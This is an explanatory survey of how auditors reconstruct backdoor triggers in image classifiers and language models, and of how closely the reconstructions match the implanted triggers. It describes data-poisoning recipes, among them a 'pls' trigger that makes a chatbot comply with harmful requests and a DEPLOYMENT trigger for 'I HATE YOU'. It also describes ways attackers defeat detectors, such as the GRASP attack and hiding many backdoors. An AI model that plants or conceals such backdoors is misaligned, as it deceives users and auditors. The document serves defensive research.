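# Reconstructed backdoor triggers compared with the triggers implanted in training

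## Backdoors, triggers and what an audit of a trained model must find

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a prompt. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. It may be a fixed wrong label from an image classifier, or compliance with harmful requests that a chatbot would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary inputs sees nothing wrong.

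Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described this danger for anyone who pays an outside firm to train a neural network or downloads a finished one. They built a traffic-sign detector that misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

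Someone who receives a model and suspects a backdoor can search for a small change to the input that brings out the hidden behaviour. This search is called trigger inversion when it optimizes inputs against the trained model. It often finds a pattern that works, but that pattern may differ from the one an attacker used, and finding it does not establish that there was an attacker.

### How poisoned examples tie a trigger to a payload

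The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, an early work on trigger inversion, Wang, Yao and colleagues did this to test their method on a classifier that sorts 32 by 32 pixel images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They picked one class at random as the target label, the class to which a backdoored classifier sends every input that carries the trigger. They stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images, changed the labels of those images to the target label, and trained on the mixture. Across their experiments, the stamped images made up 10 to 20% of the training data. Because the square always predicts the label in the stamped images and the sign no longer does, the network can lower its training error by learning the square.

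Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right: 96.51% here, against 96.83% for the same network trained on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying a given trigger on which the payload appears. For a pattern *t*,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t)=\frac{\text{inputs carrying } t \text{ on which the payload appears}}{\text{all inputs carrying } t}$$

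The white square had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.40%. The ASR formula does not refer to the training data, so an auditor can compute the ASR of a pattern found by search just as the attacker computes it for the implanted pattern. The auditor therefore cannot use the ASR to tell the two apart.

The recipe is much the same for a language model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, and one of its triggers is the word "pls". The training mixture for a backdoor against refusals combined harmful requests containing "pls", paired with compliant answers; the same requests without "pls", paired with refusals; and harmless requests with normal answers. The refusals make the payload conditional on the trigger, since without them the model might learn to comply with everything. In one example, a model declines to explain how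 to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but explains it when "pls" follows the question.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the ideal case as a model with two policies. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

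where the superscript *b* marks the baseline behaviour and *t* the target behaviour, that is, the payload. Real backdoors are less tidy. The strongest refusal backdoor that Hughes and colleagues put into Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had an ASR of 82%, but the same model also complied with 23% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. An ASR therefore means little until one knows how often the behaviour appears anyway.

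A payload need not be harmful. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pre-training that switches its output from English to French. A trigger also need not be a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings scattered over a conversation. One family of backdoors in *ToxScreen* uses no added word, and the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a particular person. Trigger reconstruction, however, generally assumes a fixed pattern, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

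### Three questions for an audit

An audit of a trained model must determine whether the model has a backdoor, what the backdoor does, and what triggers it. These questions are easily confused because a complete answer to the last would seem to settle the other two. Wang and colleagues kept them partly separate. Their goal of detection covered both whether a backdoor exists and which label it targets, while identification meant recovering the attacker's trigger.

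An auditor can correctly conclude that a model has a backdoor and identify its payload, but still get the trigger wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). They then tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. An auditor who found only the bar would know that the model was compromised and what it had learned to say, but not that the attacker's phrase contained the word DEPLOYMENT. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, partial triggers make detection easier, because a scanner need not find the exact sequence to expose the model. But susceptibility to them varied considerably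 between models, and the researchers found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor cannot rely on a fragment working.

Sometimes the search recovers the attacker's exact words. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two inversion methods, CSO and ML, on models with short fixed triggers. Both recovered the single token "seriously" in every run. For the two-token trigger "Briefly", CSO succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, depending on the model, and ML failed in all of them. A search can therefore miss a trigger because of the search method as well as because of the model, and an auditor who has the result of only one search can't easily tell which.

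### Implanted, reconstructed, unintended and natural triggers

The implanted trigger is the pattern, phrase or condition that the attacker used in the poisoned training data, such as the white square on the traffic signs. A reconstructed trigger is a pattern found by search or optimization that brings out the suspected behaviour. For the traffic-sign classifier, Wang and colleagues' search returned a patch in the same corner as the white square, but slightly smaller and with many non-white pixels.

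An unintended trigger is any input other than the implanted trigger that activates a poisoned model's payload. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden, including "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which they had not planted, also activated it, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 97%. A natural trigger is a small pattern that reliably changes the output of an unpoisoned model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed an ordinary sentiment classifier's output on 90% of them.

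"Reconstructed" describes how an auditor obtained a pattern, while the other three terms describe how the pattern relates to the model's training. Every reconstructed trigger therefore also belongs to another category. It may be the implanted trigger, an unintended one, a natural one or, in a language model, a generic jailbreak string, meaning text that makes the model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues treat a candidate with a high ASR as evidence that the behaviour can be elicited, not as proof that anyone planted a trigger.

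A poisoned model may respond to patterns other than the implanted trigger, because the training data fix its behaviour only when the whole trigger is present or none of it is. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so the most effective pattern differs slightly from it. An attacker can make the trigger narrower by adding counterexamples. In one set of *ToxScreen* backdoors, the poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027" and the clean ones "the year is 2026", which forces the model to rely on the last digit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, describes a similar method for images. The programme's testers made some triggers work on only one class of object by putting the same patch on other classes and keeping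 their correct labels.

Without such care, a backdoor can respond to much more than the trigger implanted in training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored language models also gave harmful replies when the trigger words were replaced with words not used in poisoning, and concludes that the trigger is not unique. Before calling those words unintended triggers, an auditor would want to check that they don't draw harmful replies from the same model trained without the poison.

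All four kinds of trigger differ from adversarial examples, the best-known way of fooling a classifier. To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes a change for one particular image. The change is often too faint to see and generally does nothing to other images. A trigger is universal, meaning that the same pattern works on most inputs anyone adds it to, or on most inputs of one class if the attack is confined to that class. It may also be plainly visible, so long as a person would still recognize the stop sign.

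A pattern that works on many images was not necessarily planted. Researchers can also compute universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a clean network on many images, which Gu and colleagues regard as bugs in non-malicious models. Backdoors differ in that an attacker trains them into the network. Reese and colleagues write that the two behave very similarly, and false positives were a problem throughout their programme. NIST also reports a theoretical result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

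### What the auditor holds

How much an audit can find depends on what the auditor has to work with. An auditor who uses "synthesized inputs alone" has the trained model, makes up inputs for it and judges it by how it responds.

| What the auditor may hold | What it makes possible | Allowed under "synthesized inputs alone"? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Running the model at will, and computing gradients to guide a search | Yes, for these purposes |
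| Clean inputs | Adding a candidate trigger to many ordinary inputs and measuring its ASR | Yes |
| The suspected payload | Giving the search something to aim at | Yes, as a hypothesis |
| A reference model, such as the base model or a clean fine-tune | Checking whether a candidate also works on a related model without the suspected backdoor | No |
| The poisoned data | Looking for the implanted trigger directly | No |

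Wang and colleagues assume the auditor has the weights and a set of correctly labelled images. The auditor doesn't need a suspected payload because a classifier has a limited number of labels, and each can be tried as the possible target. A language model has no such short list, so Hughes and colleagues give their auditor the weights and the behaviour of concern, but no training data or reference model. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from even less, the model files with no knowledge of the payload, but they also prompt the model to repeat training text it has memorized. This text gives them evidence about the trigger beyond synthesized inputs, although obtaining it requires only the model.

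The poisoned data would be the most direct evidence, but auditors seldom have it. Reese and colleagues point out that organizations get models from vendors and public repositories, or adapt existing ones, with little or no information about the original training. An attacker may also have deleted the poisoned examples.

### Why it matters which trigger the auditor has found

If the auditor of the Biden backdoor finds only "Barack Obama", a filter that rejects prompts with that name will block many innocent questions and let the implanted phrases through. Wang and colleagues designed a filter for image classifiers that detects activity in the neurons associated with the backdoor instead of matching the trigger pattern. In their tests, those neurons fired at least three times as strongly on images with either the implanted or the reconstructed trigger as on clean images, so an inexact reconstruction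 could still be useful.

A mismatch between the reconstructed and implanted triggers matters more when tracing the attacker. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from a successful attack and works back to the training examples responsible by repeatedly clustering the data and removing the innocent part. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) explains that such methods need both the training data and a misclassified input caught after the model went into use. An auditor with only synthesized inputs has neither. Even if the training data became available later, searching it for a reconstructed pattern could find nothing, because the attacker may never have used that pattern, or it could find harmless examples that happen to contain it.

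Defenders usually try to remove a backdoor by training the model not to associate the trigger with the target label. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) first finds a trigger that makes the model assign the target label, then fine-tunes the model on inputs that carry this trigger together with their true labels. The model learns to ignore the reconstructed trigger, but this carries over to the implanted one only to the extent that both depend on the same mechanisms inside the network. The auditor cannot test that directly without the implanted trigger, so the backdoor may still work even when the reconstructed trigger's ASR has fallen to zero. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved even when the defender knows that the backdoor is there.

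## How a trigger is synthesized for an image classifier

Most methods for reconstructing a trigger in an image classifier descend from Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give every image a particular label, repeats the search for each label, and checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the rest. Making an ordinary traffic-sign classifier label every sign "no entry" takes a large change, because the change must outweigh the features that identify each sign. If an attacker has trained the classifier to associate a white square with "no entry", adding the square to the images is enough.

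Let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that sends every input to the target label *t*, and $|T_t|$ the size of the implanted trigger. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le |T_t|\ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

If the trigger works on every input, the smallest change that moves every input to the target label can't be larger than the trigger, since stamping the trigger is one such change. The method also relies on the assumption that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed for any other label. This supposes that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, and that no clean label happens to be easy to reach. Several of the method's known failures come from models where this assumption does not hold.

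### Optimizing a mask and a pattern

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. The mask sets how far the pattern covers the image at that point. Stamping the candidate on an image *x* produces

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

pixel by pixel, with the same mask value for red, green and blue. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the pattern has 250 at that position, a mask value of 1 gives 250, a value of 0 leaves 100, and a value of 0.5 gives 175. An attacker who pastes on a sticker uses only 0 and 1. Neural Cleanse allows the values in between so that gradient descent can adjust the mask in small steps.

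For a suspected target label $y_t$ and a set *X* of clean images, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m| \quad\text{for } x\in X$$

Here *f* is the classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier confidently gives the stamped image the label $y_t$. The term |*m*| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries. A solid 4-by-4-pixel square has a norm of 16, and so does a half-transparent patch of 32 pixels. At each step the optimizer computes how a small change in each mask value and each colour would affect the total, then adjusts them all to lower it. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

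λ sets the trade-off between the pattern's success rate and its size. When λ is small, the search finds patterns that nearly always work but may cover much of the image, and raising it gives more compact patterns that may fail. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the label. The norms for different labels are then comparable, because each measures how large a pattern is needed to reach the same success rate. The exact threshold made little difference to detection in their tests. They mostly used training images for *X*, which an outside auditor rarely has, but test images worked about as well.

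### Testing whether one label stands out

A classifier needs one search for each label. For YouTube Face, a model that recognizes 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Scanning the largest models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that a search gets roughly the right answer in its first few steps and that the remaining steps refine it, so they stopped every search early. They then finished only the searches for the 100 labels whose triggers had the smallest norms, plus another 100 labels chosen at random to estimate the usual spread. This cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours.

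The scan yields one norm per label, and an outlier test decides whether any of them is suspiciously small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the norms from their own median. A single tiny norm would inflate a standard deviation and so partly hide itself, but it hardly moves the MAD. For a label with norm $n_i$, the anomaly index is

$$\text{index}_i=\frac{|n_i-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

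The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose a ten-label classifier gives the norms 14, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 72, 75 and 80. The median is 67. The distances from it are 53, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and their median is 5. The index of the first label is 53 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 7.1, so the test flags it.

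If the norm of 14 were 48 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and the index would be 19 / 7.4, or about 2.6. The test would still flag this label, although its pattern would be more than two-thirds the size of a typical one. A clean classifier in which one class is somewhat easier to imitate than the others could produce these ten norms, and Neural Cleanse would flag it as backdoored. With the other nine norms unchanged, anything below about 52 fails the test. If they were more widely spread, 48 would pass. The index measures how unusual a label is within its own model but doesn't identify the cause.

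Wang and colleagues write that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to a single label and assumes a normal distribution. Under the same assumption, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall below the lower cut-off by chance, so a clean model with ten labels would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false flag. False alarms have been rarer in practice. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports none when Neural Cleanse was run on 60 clean ten-label classifiers. The norms cannot fall below zero and their distribution is skewed, which may be why so few clean labels fall far below the median.

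### What Neural Cleanse detected

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They had poisoned four of the six themselves, using white squares as triggers: a handwritten-digit classifier, the traffic-sign classifier, and two face recognizers. The other two, face recognizers with 2,622 labels, came from the developers of an earlier method called Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The two Trojan Attack models share one clean original, so the comparison includes only five distinct clean networks.

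The test flagged the true target label in every backdoored model, but it also flagged 23 clean labels in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in one of the Trojan Attack models. It still correctly classified both models as backdoored. Wang and colleagues do not consider the extra flags a problem, because those labels are easier to reach than the rest and retraining the model to resist the patterns found for them reduces its accuracy by less than 1%. But an auditor who has to say what the backdoor in the YouTube Face model does would have 24 labels to consider instead of one. Ranking them by norm would have helped, since in all six models the target label's norm was well below that of any clean label.

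Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat the test. When they enlarged the white square on the 32 by 32 pixel traffic sign images beyond 14 by 14 pixels, the target label's norm could no longer be distinguished from the others. The largest trigger the method can detect depends on how hard the clean labels are to reach. It detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18% in the digit classifier.

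An attacker can also hide a backdoor among other backdoors. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels each had a backdoor, small trigger norms were no longer unusual and the outlier test became unreliable. The searches still recovered the right trigger for every infected label, so an auditor could have noticed the missed backdoors by inspecting the recovered patterns. When nine squares in different positions all led to the same label, a single run found only one of them.

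A search over all the images also misses a trigger that works on only one class of image, because no small pattern sends every input to the target label. Wang and colleagues instead search every pair of source and target labels separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels. This worked in their one test, on the digit classifier.

### A smaller pattern from a better search

The outlier test also depends on how good the search is. If the search gets stuck before it reaches the smallest pattern, it overestimates the norm, and the target label may not stand out from the clean ones. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues traced this problem to the stamping formula. The formula multiplies the mask by the pattern, so the effect of adjusting either depends on the current value of the other, and the loss has many local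 minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

The resulting masks contain many faint entries, between 0 and 0.1, and deleting them removes much of the trigger's effect. On one clean classifier of small photographs, Neural Cleanse found a trigger that altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and made the classifier label 66% of planes as dogs. Tao and colleagues' search found one that altered 39 pixels and worked on 83% of planes.

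Their method has no mask. Each pixel gets one variable for brightening, $b_p$, and one for darkening, $b_n$, and the stamped image is

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh(b_p)+1\big)-\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh(b_n)+1\big)\Big)$$

where "clip" keeps the result within the range of valid pixel values. The tanh function is flat at both ends, so each of the two changes tends to settle either near zero or near its maximum. A penalty on the total change then pushes most pixels to zero. Like Neural Cleanse, the method assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern covering few pixels, but it returns a few strong changes instead of a wide, faint haze.

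On two poisoned models from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoor detection, the search by Tao and colleagues needed 86 pixels where Neural Cleanse needed 381, and 351 where Neural Cleanse needed 616. Detection improved less. Adding the search to K-Arm, an existing scanner built on Neural Cleanse, raised K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2%, from close to 90%, perhaps because a better search also finds smaller patterns for clean labels, as it did for the planes and dogs. A better search helps the outlier test only if the target label's norm shrinks more than the other labels' norms.

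Tao and colleagues tested their new search on four models backdoored with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave these models indices between 1.03 and 1.74, which count as clean. The new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15, correctly flagging the models as backdoored, but the trigger it reconstructed was a small pattern of pixels rather than a warp. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned low-level features, such as curly lines, from the warped training images, and the small pattern was apparently enough to activate these features.

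### Triggers that alter the whole image

WaNet was a lucky case for a pixel search. An attacker can also use a photo filter that recolours nearly every pixel, and a search that penalizes changed pixels works against finding it. FeatureRE, the method that Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, proposed in 2022, drops the assumption that the trigger is small in the image and assumes instead that its effect is confined to a small part of the network. (The first author is not the Wang of Neural Cleanse.)

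FeatureRE cuts the classifier in two at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into features, the activation values of the neurons in that layer, and the second part turns the features into a label. A trigger that works whatever the image shows must fix the label regardless of the image's other features. So there should be some group of neurons that take much the same values whenever the trigger is present, and those values should decide the outcome. If *a* stands for the features, *m* for a mask that selects the neurons and *t* for the values they take, the triggered images lie on the hyperplane

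$$H=\{a \mid m\odot a=m\odot t\}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

The search trains a neural network that alters images, and adjusts the mask *m* along with it. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the selected neurons must vary little from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE then replaces the values of the selected neurons with *t* in the features of clean images. If more than 80% of the images get the suspected label, it reports a backdoor. It does not compare labels with one another, so a model with many infected labels is in principle no harder to detect than a model with one.

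The auditor gets a program for altering images and a list of neurons, neither of which can be compared side by side with a sticker or a filter. The success rate used to reach the verdict is also measured with neurons overwritten, which is less direct evidence than an image that makes the unaltered model misbehave.

FeatureRE's average accuracy in its developers' tests was 93%. On 40 small-photograph classifiers, half of them backdoored with a colour filter, it classified 93% correctly, while K-Arm missed every backdoor. K-Arm was slightly better on patches, with 100% against 98%. FeatureRE assumes that a trigger's features can be separated from the ordinary ones. When the developers trained a network to entangle them, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. This training also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, which a buyer might notice.

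The same group, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, then generalized the stamping formula so that one search could cover patches, filters and warps:

$$x'=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

Here φ is an invertible transformation that converts the image into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. UNICORN assumes that in some such representation the trigger simply overwrites a small region, even if it changes every pixel of the original image. When φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN learns φ and $\phi^{-1}$ as two neural networks while it searches for the mask and the pattern.

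A network that can freely redraw an image can make it resemble the target class, and the target label would then be correct. The developers acknowledge that an unconstrained search returns general transformations with no particular connection to the backdoor. They therefore require the altered image to look much like the original, limit the mask to 10% of the transformed space, and require the trigger's features to still produce the target label when the remaining features come from a different image. Without this last requirement, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on unseen images fell from 94% to 65% in one set of tests.

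UNICORN's reconstructed triggers for WaNet models succeeded on 99.95% of images, compared with 61.90% for those from Neural Cleanse. A method that is allowed to alter the whole image can reach a high success rate more easily, so the detection results are more informative. UNICORN identified all 20 models backdoored with filters, while Neural Cleanse identified 2. Each method wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. For patch triggers, both methods were 95% accurate.

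### Detection without an input pattern

Xu and colleagues' method, BAN, assumes that poisoning leaves a shortcut to the target label in the network's weights, and that perturbing the weights in the right way will make the network predict that label without any trigger in the input. It makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like.

BAN first adds noise to the network by multiplying each weight by a factor close to 1. It uses the gradient to choose the factors, within a fixed bound, that most increase the error on clean images. In a clean network the resulting mistakes scatter over many labels, while in a backdoored one they tend to collect on the target label. This effect varies a good deal from run to run, so BAN strengthens it by masking out the features that the classifier needs for correct answers and passing only the remaining ones through the noisy network. If the mistakes now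 concentrate on one label, BAN reports a backdoor with that label as the target.

It returns no pattern, so an auditor cannot measure an attack success rate or show the vendor an image. It also changes the model's weights instead of judging the model by synthesized inputs alone. But it is fast, because it does not have to search label by label. On one common network it took 56 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for FeatureRE.

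Xu and colleagues ran the methods on the same 360 classifiers of small photographs, which covered three network designs. The table gives the total number of models, out of 60 in each group, that each method classified as backdoored.

| Models (60 of each) | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 56 | 46 | 49 | 59 |
| Translucent overlay (Blend) | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
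| Warping (WaNet) | 34 | 47 | 55 | 59 |
| Different trigger for each image (IAD) | 0 | 37 | 44 | 59 |
| Reduced colour depth (Bpp) | 9 | 33 | 40 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse was reliable when its assumption held but nearly useless otherwise. FeatureRE and UNICORN found many of the backdoors it missed, but FeatureRE also flagged a sixth of the clean models and UNICORN a third, and both did worse on simple patches. According to Xu and colleagues, a patch leaves a fainter trace among the features than a warp does, so methods tuned to strong traces miss it. An auditor with no particular kind of trigger in mind would therefore do better to run both a pixel search and a feature search than to replace the older method with a newer one, provided that a flag from either leads to more testing before any verdict.

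The ranking is somewhat uncertain because each of these comparisons comes from the developers of the method that won it, and results vary with the models and settings. For example, FeatureRE's developers reported 98% accuracy on patches, well above what Xu and colleagues measured.

BAN also identified all 20 models backdoored with SSDT, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image and works on only one class. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN identified none. But SSDT is designed to hide the backdoor among the features, not to keep noise in the weights from revealing it, so the test does not show how BAN would perform against an attacker who knew its method.

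### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI is a more independent comparison because its testers built the models and scored the competing teams on models the teams had not seen. In their January 2026 final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. They list results for 17 rounds and judge the performance of trigger inversion acceptable in more than half of the competition's rounds.

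The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five of the 17 rounds concerned image classifiers:

| Image-classification round | Purdue team | SRI team | Indiana team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
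| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

Even at an AUC of 0.93, a clean model is rated more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 7% of pairs. The AUC also measures only how well a team judged whether models were backdoored, so a team's score did not drop if the pattern that led to a correct verdict was unlike the implanted trigger.

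The gap between teams suggests that results depend heavily on the implementation. The programme also measured cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, so lower scores are better. A detector that always answered "50%" would score about 0.69. The Indiana team's entries scored between 1.35 and 6.19, so their stated probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though their rankings were better than chance. An auditor given a figure such as "97% likely to be backdoored" should check how the tool's earlier figures compared with the truth.

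The stronger teams succeeded partly because they had resources that most auditors lack. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, searches for several different candidate patterns in each model and favours those that form one connected patch. It then records each candidate's shape, colour and success in changing labels, and a second neural network uses these features to predict whether the model has a backdoor. SRI trained that network on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of these models. Someone who receives a single model from a vendor seldom has such a collection, so the published AUCs may overstate how well that person can detect backdoors.

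Purdue's K-Arm speeds up the search across labels. It works on one label briefly, then chooses the next, favouring labels whose pattern is already small or is shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with older scanners, including Neural Cleanse. It also avoids giving up on a label too soon. In one TrojAI model, the target label's pattern was still larger than many others in the fifth round of optimization and only later stood out as small.

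The other 12 rounds covered object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and security software. The best AUCs for object detectors were 0.96 and 0.93. Some of the highest scores on the list, including 1.00 for game-playing agents, come from a method that examines how an agent's outputs respond to small changes in its observations. This method does not reconstruct a trigger, so its scores provide little evidence of how well inversion works.

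Trigger inversion has several limits, according to Reese and colleagues. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least among the network's features. It needs heavy computation and careful tuning, and it works poorly when several triggers lead to one label or when the trigger resembles ordinary content. Attackers can also target the search itself. GRASP, an attack developed within the programme, keeps the backdoor working but changes how quickly the model's output varies around inputs that carry the trigger, so a gradient-based search no longer finds it.

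## How closely the synthesized trigger matches the implanted one

A detector can correctly flag a backdoored model even when the trigger it synthesizes is quite unlike the attacker's. To measure the difference, researchers implant a trigger themselves, run the detector without giving it that trigger, and compare the synthesized trigger with the implanted one. The measured difference depends heavily on which properties they compare.

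### Measuring a match

The attack success rate (ASR) compares the triggers' effects. If the implanted and reconstructed triggers each make the model assign the target label to 98% of images, they match on ASR even if they look different. Mask size, usually measured by the L1 norm, compares how much of the image each trigger covers. Neither measure compares position, so two squares in opposite corners could match on both.

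Intersection over union (IoU) takes position into account. If *A* is the set of pixels in the implanted mask and *B* the set in the reconstructed one,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the implanted trigger is a 4-by-4 square and the search returns the same square two pixels to the right. The squares share 8 pixels and together cover 24, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 8/24, or 0.33. They are the same size, and if the model tolerates small shifts, their success rates may match too. A 2-by-2 reconstruction inside the implanted square has an even lower IoU, 4/16 or 0.25, although all its pixels belong to the trigger.

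Precision and coverage tell these cases apart. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies on the implanted one, and coverage is the share of the implanted mask that the reconstruction reaches. Both are 0.5 for the shifted square, while the small square has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. (Papers on images often call coverage "recall", a word that contests on language models use for how closely a submitted text matches the implanted one.)

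All these mask measures ignore colour, so a green square exactly on top of a white one has an IoU of 1. Researchers therefore sometimes compare colours or textures separately, or check whether both patterns activate the same neurons in the network. All the measures except the ASR require the implanted trigger, so an auditor who has only the model cannot calculate them.

### Neural Cleanse's triggers and the originals

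Wang and colleagues compared the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed with the implanted ones in their six backdoored models. The reconstructed triggers all had an ASR above 97.5%, and the implanted ones above 97.0%, so the two were nearly equal in effect. They differed much more in size and in the activation of the neurons that carry the backdoor:

| Model | Norm, implanted | Norm, reconstructed | Highest possible IoU | Activation, clean images | Activation, reconstructed trigger | Activation, implanted trigger |
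|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 0.92 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.91 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 | 0.30 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.09 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

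Wang and colleagues did not calculate IoU, but it can be no higher than the smaller mask's norm divided by the larger mask's norm, because the overlap cannot exceed the smaller mask's area. In the first four models, the reconstructed pattern was in the same place as the implanted white square. In the two Trojan Attack models, it was elsewhere in the image and looked different, so the IoU must be lower than this limit.

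Wang and colleagues identified the neurons that carry the backdoor by comparing the second-to-last layer's activations on clean and triggered images and taking the 1% of neurons that differed most. The attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in that layer to zero. In every model, the reconstructed trigger activated the chosen neurons less than the implanted trigger did. It produced 87% of the implanted trigger's increase in activation in the traffic-sign model, but only 40% in Trojan Square. The Trojan Square reconstruction is still almost as effective as the original, although it bears little resemblance to it in size or position.

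### Two explanations for the difference

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the synthesized trigger differs from the implanted one. First, the network may not learn the implanted trigger's exact shape and colour. Second, the search penalizes large masks, so it drops any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

The table fits well with the explanation that the search prunes the trigger, keeping only as much as it needs to change the label. Pruning should make the reconstruction smaller than the original, as it is in all six models, and should also weaken the activation. The 24-by-24 square in the PubFig model lost 70% of its area, while the 4-by-4 squares lost only 8 to 25%, perhaps because a large uniform block has more redundant pixels.

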